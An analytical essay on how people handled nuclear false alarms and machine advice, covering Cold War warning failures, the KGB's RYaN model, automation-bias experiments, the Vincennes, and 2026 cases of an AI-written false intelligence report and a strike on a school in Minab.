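Software might have helped most on B-59 while the submarine was underwater. A program trained on recordings of explosions could perhaps have told practice charges from real ones, and a program with access to the American procedure could have recognised the request to surface. But the procedure had never reached the submarine, and because B-59 couldn't contact Moscow, any software aboard would have had the same out-of-date information as the captain.

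AI decision support could easily have made things worse on the conning tower. Low-flying planes, cannon fire, nearby explosions and guns pointed at the boat would all have counted as signs of an attack, and a program applying a written rule that allows a captain to respond to an "armed attack" would have had little basis for advising restraint. The evidence against an attack was the direction of the shells, which Arkhipov could see from where he stood. He could also see that Savitsky was exhausted and frightened, which a tool that assessed only the enemy would not have counted as a risk.

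### The officers nobody remembers

Petrov thought his colleagues would have raised the alarm. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, as Kania also suspects, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty that night.

The best evidence on this comes from a malfunction in the mid-1970s, because it includes both people who obeyed an automatically generated order and people who did not. Podvig describes the incident from an account by Valery Yarynich, the rocket forces veteran who defended Perimeter. The command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. Of the roughly thirty centres involved, only one, at division level, obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake.

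One in thirty is about 3 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent, and the centres may have consulted one another. An unexpected order to raise readiness also differs from a screen showing incoming missiles. Still, Petrov thought professional soldiers like these would obey, and nearly all of them declined to. Podvig adds that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and interpreted odd signals accordingly. Petrov's doubts may have been less unusual than he believed.

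A low rate of obedience to false orders protects some command arrangements much better than others. If each of thirty centres independently has a one in thirty chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one obeys is about 64 per cent. That would be disastrous if any single unit could start a nuclear war, and the submarines of 1962 came close to that arrangement. Requiring several command posts to accept a warning in turn is much safer, unless they all rely on the same software.

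The famous cases don't show how common restraint was, because people mostly hear about an incident when someone held back. Suppose that half of all officers would dismiss a false alarm and half would pass it on. If historians learned of 90 per cent of the dismissals but only 10 per cent of the alarms passed on, nine out of ten known cases would involve restraint. A false alarm that led to full nuclear war might also go unrecorded, because few historians might survive.

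There are good reasons to expect such a gap. An officer who passes on a false alarm that a superior then cancels has made a routine mistake and receives no recognition for it. Accounts of the Soviet system suggest that alarms reached the General Staff's command post fairly regularly, yet almost none of the people who handled them are known by name. Even the stories of restraint were slow to appear. Petrov said nothing for ten years because he was ashamed that the system had failed, and the submarine commanders tried to suppress their story for almost forty.

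## How other false warnings were caught, and a Soviet computer model of surprise attack

The American officers who handled false alarms in 1979 and 1980 are as little known as most of their Soviet counterparts, but many of their records are now public. Three times, computers showed hundreds or thousands of missiles on the way. The officers dismissed each warning within minutes, mainly because the satellites and radars detected nothing, and they did not have to break a rule or trust a hunch to do it.

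Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the first alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), and the later ones in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) then gave the results of the two senators' own investigation for the Senate. Russia has published nothing comparable about the Norwegian rocket that caused an alarm in 1995. The evidence is mostly President Yeltsin's own remarks and later accounts by officials and journalists.

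| Alarm | Cause | What screens showed | Evidence against it | Time to resolve | How high it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on live displays | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Six to eight minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | Failed chip | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 land-based ones | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Doubted within minutes; formally over after 32 | Threat assessment conference |
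| 6 June 1980 | Same chip | About 2,000 land-based missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Doubted after about two minutes; bomber alert over after 17 | Missile display conference |
| 25 January 1995 | A real research rocket | One missile, apparently from a submarine | The rocket's path, away from Russia | Several minutes | President Yeltsin |

### Test data on live screens

In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had planned to test new warning software at Cheyenne Mountain, its headquarters in Colorado, by simulating a world war on an offline backup system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce exactly how the simulation got onto the live displays. These records differ from the usual account, which Lin gives,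 that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the false attack had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's staff did not at first recognise it as false and began the procedures for a mass raid.

But some sensor data bypassed NORAD's computer and went directly to the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers there had noticed that the sensors did not match the display. The satellites were working and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles.

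Brown told Carter that a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers but not the president, settled the matter in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

The decisive evidence was that the sensors detected nothing. Suppose a working satellite would detect 99 per cent of mass attacks. If it shows nothing, the odds of such an attack fall by a factor of about 100. If a radar that would have detected 90 per cent of them by then also shows nothing, the odds fall by another factor of about 10, provided the two would not fail together. The fused display in the earlier hypothetical false alarm left out this kind of evidence.

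The blank sensors also qualify Lin's point that an AI judging only the data on the tape would have reported an attack. The point holds for software that relied on NORAD's computer, but software at SAC with access to the direct sensor lines would have had the same contradictory evidence as SAC's officers.

Brown thought the episode showed that people could override computer mistakes, though he told Carter it caused him "real concern". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

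### A chip that typed twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Until June 1980 these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. That month a 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff had no display showing what they were sending to the other posts.

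At 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. At one point a screen showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

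Two of those reasons would not have helped in November, when the false attack was coherent and appeared at several command posts at once. Only the check against the sensors worked both times.

Within two minutes, without waiting for that check, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. It deliberately acted on ambiguous warnings so that its aircraft would not be destroyed on the ground. Later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference triggered more precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

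Three days later NORAD installed a program to detect the fault and ran the same equipment again to reproduce it. The program did not identify the error immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then removed the missile counts from its test messages and added a screen that showed what it was sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Officers had already been making that comparison, but they had not been required to make it before the first alert.

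The June alarm may have come closer to reaching Carter than the official reports suggest. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a phone call at three in the morning warning of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

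June 1980 fits these calls better than November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave them. The June alarm came at night in Washington, whereas the November one came mid-morning. The June displays also showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and then 2,020 land-based ones. The Archive reports that Colonel William Odom, who made the calls in Gates's account, wrote on 3 June that he had monitored the previous night's conference and found it "eerie".

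Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied these alarms, argues that they could have ended worse in a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence was unlikely in an ordinary year. In 1979, American officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, which would have taken up about 0.15 per cent of the year if each lasted ten minutes. In a crisis, though, both sides might launch or move more weapons, so the sensors would be more likely to be detecting something when a computer failed.

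Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite concern, asking whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still searching for the source of false data.

### What the two-sensor rule can catch

Requiring satellites and radars to agree before believing an attack is under way is most useful when an object could trigger a false warning from only one of them. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. A 4 a.m. call left Colonel Odom to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A falling rocket body has no burning engine, so a satellite looking for launches should have detected nothing.

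The rule does not help when both kinds of sensor correctly detect a rocket. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and officers had to work out where one of them was going. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that its possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

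The rule also did not determine who joined the discussion. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences on possible threats and four threat assessment conferences. Two of those four were held for the November and June alarms, in which no sensor had detected anything.

Under procedures in force by 1977, a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference once NORAD rated its confidence in an attack as medium or high. In November and June, the people making that judgement could see that the sensors had detected nothing. If software supplied the rating, it would have more influence than the word "advisory" suggests, because a medium rating would be enough to bring in the president.

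Hart and Goldwater also wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it. They admitted there had been little formal study of the question, but nobody they interviewed disagreed.

### A real rocket over the Norwegian Sea

In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. On a Russian early-warning radar, a large multistage rocket climbing from that direction looked much like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow weeks earlier that a launch was coming, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within several minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

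The rocket was real, so a second sensor could not have exposed this warning as an illusion. Russia's satellites mainly watched American missile fields, and seeing no launches there would have made a mass attack unlikely without ruling out a single missile from a submarine. The best evidence was the launch notice in Moscow. Matching radar tracks against announced launches is clerical work that software does well, and this alarm is a good reason to use it in early warning.

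Writers disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had political reasons to dramatise the episode. There is also no public evidence that Russian missile crews prepared to fire. Still, this is the only one of the four alarms known to have reached a head of state, and the radar that triggered it was working correctly.

### How the KGB's model scored the danger

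RYaN, the Soviet programme that was looking for signs of a surprise attack when Petrov's alarm sounded, was meant to give warning much earlier than any radar. Much of the public evidence about its computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the American government partly declassified in 2015. The Board relied in part on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, and censors have removed many of its other sources, so the details are less certain than those of the American alarms.

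The KGB put the model into service in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could not assess the strategic balance without one. The program used 40,000 weighted data items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

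The model scored Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security.

A score like this can fall without any hostile act. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by 12.5 per cent, the score would have dropped from 45 to 40. The data included economic strength, so an American economic boom, as well as a missile build-up, could have contributed to that drop.

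The model also relied on KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The computer measured only superiority, so a score of 45 was no evidence that any American leader wanted a war. In the late 1940s the United States had a far greater advantage, as the only country with nuclear weapons, and had not attacked. But the score looked scientific, and the Board suspected that this appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

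### Reports written to satisfy Moscow

The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for preparations for an attack. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, gave a new unit until November to prepare the first requirements, although the unit asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the requirements were poorly conceived. The list included NATO's war plans and President Reagan's airborne headquarters, but also the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

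None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed an attack was imminent, but their station had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. A report that an officer would send whether or not an attack was coming is worthless as evidence, yet an analyst in Moscow who received ten of them could easily count ten warnings. The Board never saw the model's individual data items, so it is unclear how much such reports could change the score.

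### RYaN and Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version tested new release procedures and included messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the raised alert at American bases and check for signs of an attack. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet Union also flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Soviet air units suspended their other flights for a week, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them.

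The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried and that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger". It conceded that it was hard to gauge how worried they were, and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that the exercise did not nearly cause a war, that the Warsaw Pact observed it calmly, and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time.

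The military measures the Board lists suggest some alarm, but the commanders may just have been cautious. The computer model probably had little to do with these measures, because it produced reports monthly and the exercise lasted five days. A partly censored passage in the Board's report mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the Board found no apparent link between the model and military plans. At most, the model helped convince leaders before the exercise that the danger was growing, and even that is doubtful if Miles is right about the state of RYaN.

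American restraint during Able Archer depended more on individual judgement than it had in 1979 or 1980. General Leonard Perroots, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, later wrote that photographs from 9 November showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes his account. The officers in charge of the exercise did not respond to this unusual alert. The Board thought they had made the right decision but had acted from "instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

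American analysts then made their own overconfident judgement without a computer model. In 1984 they twice reported that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of conflict. The Board said they should have set out several explanations, each with its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. If Miles is right, the analysts' conclusion was close to the truth, but they had too little evidence to be so sure.

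### Where the comparison with present AI fails

RYaN's model was an early form of decision support, but it is a poor guide to how present AI would perform. It reduced a huge question to one number and could not read an agent's report or suggest an innocent explanation for a NATO exercise. A current language model could do both, and might detect that the London station's reports were repetitive. It could also produce an argument that an attack was real, as with Petrov's five missiles. A leader with a month to consider a score is also in a very different position from an officer with a few minutes to judge a warning. Nobody has shown that RYaN's model changed a Soviet decision, so it cannot establish that leaders follow such advice.

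Soviet leaders had no independent way to check the model, and better software alone would not have given them one. SAC's officers could compare NORAD's display with sensors that the faulty computer did not control, so ordinary procedure exposed the error. The Politburo, by contrast, received a score from the KGB, which had chosen the assumption behind it, entered the data and ordered the reports that seemed to support it. The officers in London had good reasons to doubt those reports, and two of them told their station chief so, but Moscow kept asking for more.

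## Whether people defer to machine advice

Researchers can count in experiments how often people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them, but historians cannot measure how far RYaN's score swayed the Politburo. Researchers test for two opposite errors, automation bias (trusting a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement).

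### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

In a 2022 survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

Participants had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds for each plane and some of its features were hidden. After they answered, a supposed teammate recommended an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. In a few rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood.

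The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some participants read that it had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still being tested. The researchers also randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a participant's first answer about half the time, regardless of the participant's skill. People therefore switched to the adviser's answer in at most about 46 per cent of disagreements, and in fewer if some changed an answer that the adviser had agreed with.

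This rate measures reliance on advice, which can be sensible. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice planes correctly, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable to follow an adviser with extensive training. Participants had no way to find out that the advice was no better than chance.

People were also not especially deferential to machines. They changed their answers most often on a human's advice when the adviser was well tested, but more often on an AI's advice when the adviser was still in testing. Some apparent automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to listen to a colleague.

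The study's best-known finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

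If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them more credulous than no introduction. But the differences are modest, and very few people scored at the top of the index. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants gave fully correct answers to both knowledge questions.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. This fits the earlier worry about officers who lose the skill to read raw data, because people who cannot judge the evidence themselves have little reason to reject the machine's advice.

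### How West Point cadets compared

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

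The paper gives two sets of switching rates. In its summary statistics, the public changed their answers in 23 per cent of advised rounds and the cadets in 14 per cent. Its comparison of adviser types uses lower overall rates of 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. It is unclear why the two sets differ, though the lower rates may leave out people who changed their answers against the advice. On either measure, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

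| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary statistics) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice (comparison of advisers) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

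The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human or AI, which made little difference. On the lower measure, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing. Neither distinction mattered much to the comparison group from the public.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The percentages in the table are low partly because they apparently include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. In a separate analysis of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex and other differences, the public had an 18 per cent chance of following the advice and the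 cadets had an 8 per cent chance.

The figures suggest that both groups rejected correct advice almost half the time, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the public. That conclusion is doubtful because the number of rounds is about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who identified the plane correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

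A rough correction is to count only the rounds in which right advice could have helped, because the person's own answer was wrong. If the advice was right in half the rounds, and people identified planes as accurately as they had in practice, the cadets would have received right advice in 258 rounds and needed it in about 59. They switched in 29, or about half of those. The public would have needed right advice in about 382 rounds and switched in 78, or about a fifth.

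If so, the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The estimate is fragile, since the cadets' result would change considerably if ten more or ten fewer rounds had correct advice. Still, the estimate is a reason not to conclude from this experiment that aversion is a much bigger problem than automation bias.

The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets' training, which includes instruction on AI and on making decisions in combat, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but once the analysis controlled for attending West Point, neither this score nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. Fewer than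 half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received a small amount of course credit.

The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did and saw more uses for it, but they were much less likely to think it more accurate than people. This suggests that people can be enthusiastic about a tool without readily believing its answers.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov's dilemma

An undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command tested something closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its 113 participants each worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

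One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the author had written it. After each of the first four crises, all three groups learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the two groups given assessments received reliable ones throughout, while the other saw the supposed AI make an obvious mistake by rating a low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

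In the fifth crisis, which served as the test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had seen only reliable AI assessments, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI advice and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail.

The sample was small. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 launched. If a few participants had decided differently, the effect would have looked much weaker. Also, 68 per cent of the participants reported no relevant expertise.

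The thesis also had no group with a human adviser. Participants might have followed a respected general just as readily, in which case the danger would come from confident advice of any kind. This matters less for nuclear risk than for psychology, because a launch caused by wrong advice from software would be just as disastrous even if a general could have caused it too.

People who had seen the AI fail once were apparently less likely to be misled by its next failure, which is relevant to training officers. The experience may have made them better judges of the AI or just made them distrust it. The test included only a false warning, so it could not show whether the same people would have dismissed a correct one.

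### What the experiments leave out

In both aircraft studies, people formed their own view before they received any advice, which is unusually favourable to human judgement. An officer with a fused display may see the machine's conclusion first and never form a separate view. The experiments measured how often people abandon a judgement, but the officer in the earlier hypothetical false alarm lacked the evidence to make one.

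The aircraft studies also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. They could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In early warning, an error of omission might mean missing a real attack, or never asking why the software had dropped a second satellite's empty readings.

Trained crews may differ from every group in these experiments. The cadets were students aged about 22 who answered alone. Warning officers work in teams, practise on one system for years and may know exactly how it fails, as Petrov did. But training can also teach crews to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes are the organisation's, not the operator's. Petrov's command centre had such a rule, ranking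 the computer above its human observers.

Nobody in these studies could kill anyone by giving the wrong answer, and no experiment can ethically reproduce what Petrov felt. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, so a president might scrutinise a warning far more closely than a survey participant would. Fear, exhaustion and overload could have the opposite effect by leaving people less able to check the warning. Both effects may well act on the same person within a few minutes.

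The longest exposure to supposedly reliable AI in any of these experiments was four crises in one sitting, but real operators might use a system for ten years. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The thesis results are consistent with this, since one visible failure was enough to restore people's caution.

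When software has a long record of accuracy, it is hard even to define excessive trust in it. Suppose an officer has watched the software classify 1,000 events without a mistake. If future events resemble those, she can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 0.3 per cent. If her own error rate is 5 per cent, she will usually do better by following the software. Her trust is justified for ordinary events, but not for a crisis unlike any of them.

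For these reasons, none of the measured rates can be used as the pass-on rate in the break-even condition. The experiments show that some people follow wrong advice even when they can check it, and that the share who do varies a good deal with who they are and what they have seen the machine do.

### Opposite lessons from the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that gathers radar and other data and displays them to the crew. Kahn and colleagues present the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

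Other writers, including Peter W. Singer, have cited the same disaster as a warning against trusting computers too much. In their account, a symbol on the ship's screens marked the plane as an assumed enemy, and the crew believed the symbol over data that pointed to an airliner.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports parts of both accounts. Aegis recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a code of the kind airliners use. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had associated a military code with it, probably because his equipment had picked up a signal from another aircraft at the airport the plane had just left.

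Aegis therefore had good data, but it is too strong to say that the system "correctly identified" the aircraft. Military aircraft can transmit the same type of code as airliners, so the data were strong evidence of an airliner but did not give the crew a definite identification to accept or reject.

The men who called out a falling altitude apparently thought they were reporting what their equipment showed, so the crew does not seem to have decided that the machine was wrong. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the officers deciding whether to fire depended on what their colleagues told them. The officers were also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack.

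The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of either bias in its pure form. Better data did not save the airliner because the evidence against an attack never reached the captain in a form that could correct his crew's reports. A modern system might have prevented the disaster by prominently displaying "climbing, probably an airliner", but it might also have combined the mistaken military code with the crew's expectation of an attack and displayed a high probability that the aircraft was a fighter.

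### A chatbot and a Chinese cargo ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated across the American armed forces, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. AI had helped to write the report, and the commanders who received it may not have known this. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

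The details come from four anonymous sources, whose account appears in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They said an analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the conclusion as an ordinary intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

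Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They worked out that AI had produced its contents and misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The second remark is the source's judgement of how China would have responded. A boarding would probably have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but China might well have only protested. CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

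Little has been officially confirmed. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence distributed by Special Operations Command Pacific. The senators were citing public reports, so their letter is not independent confirmation of what happened.

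If the anonymous account is right, this was an AI error, because the chatbot generated the false claim. The analyst did not check the claim, which looks like automation bias. The commanders' behaviour is harder to classify, because they received a document that looked like any other intelligence report and trusted it as they would trust a colleague's work. A survey cannot measure this kind of deference if every participant knows that the adviser is an algorithm.

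The incident also shows how a language model can make weak evidence look strong. A reader of the finished report could not easily separate what a source had observed from what the chatbot had inferred, even if the classified information was accurate and the analyst was competent at reading it. A false report on an enemy's nuclear preparations could reach a presidential conference in the same way.

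### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls vary, but most put the number of children killed at 120 or more. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, but according to anonymous accounts of the US military's own investigation, it was.

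By September the Pentagon had still not published that investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes an inquiry that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Outsiders therefore know about the causes only through leaks.

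The leaked accounts all describe a basic record-keeping failure. RT's *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026) summarises a June Bloomberg article based on people familiar with the investigation. RT is a Russian state broadcaster with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but the central points match other reporting. In 2019, an American analyst reviewing possible targets discovered that a site on file as an Iranian naval facility was an elementary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, and superiors missed the update.

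The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports the same two failures, that an analyst's note was missed and that systems did not exchange data. The analyst had therefore caught the error about seven years before the strike, but the correction was not where the people choosing targets would find it.

AI's role is less certain. According to a later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), the Pentagon relied on outdated data, old satellite images and the Maven Smart System, its AI software for finding and processing targets. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds that Bloomberg's sources listed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. That headline goes too far, because the sources were officials involved in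 an unpublished review, and they blamed several things besides AI.

On this evidence, the naval facility came from a false entry that had been in a human-made database since long before the war, not from AI. Planners working entirely by hand might have attacked the same building. Maven may still have made the mistake less likely to be caught. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit that used Maven before the war needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in Iraq. In the Iran war, the system helped commanders get information in minutes instead of hours or days.

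Only some of those extra hours and people went to checking, and many of the people surely repeated what was in the database. But someone comparing a file with a recent photograph could have noticed a school. If the software eliminated that person's job and planners assumed its targets had already been checked, "overreliance" is a fair description, even though the software accurately reproduced the data it received.

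The strike might also have gone ahead under the old system. The leaks do not establish whether it would have, so it is unclear whether the main problem at Minab was AI or a neglected database.

### Why officials caught one error and missed the other

The Chinese ship was an unusual target because boarding it risked a confrontation with a nuclear power, so officials had an obvious reason to recheck the evidence before acting. The school was apparently one of thousands of targets in a fast campaign, filed under a routine description. An Iranian naval site would not have seemed a surprising target on the first day of a war with Iran.

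The evidence about the ship was also easier to challenge. Once officials asked where the claim came from, they could trace it to a chatbot and compare it with the underlying intelligence. At Minab, the official database contained the same mistake, so a planner who checked the target there would not have caught it. The correction was in another system, and the planner would have needed to know that it existed.

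| | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error reportedly began | A chatbot's answer | An old entry in a target database |
| Evidence that could expose it | The intelligence behind the report | A 2019 note in an unlinked system, or a careful look at recent images |
| Reason to look again | Risk of a crisis with China | Little, for a routine target |
| Last chance to stop | Until the boarding began | Before the missiles hit |
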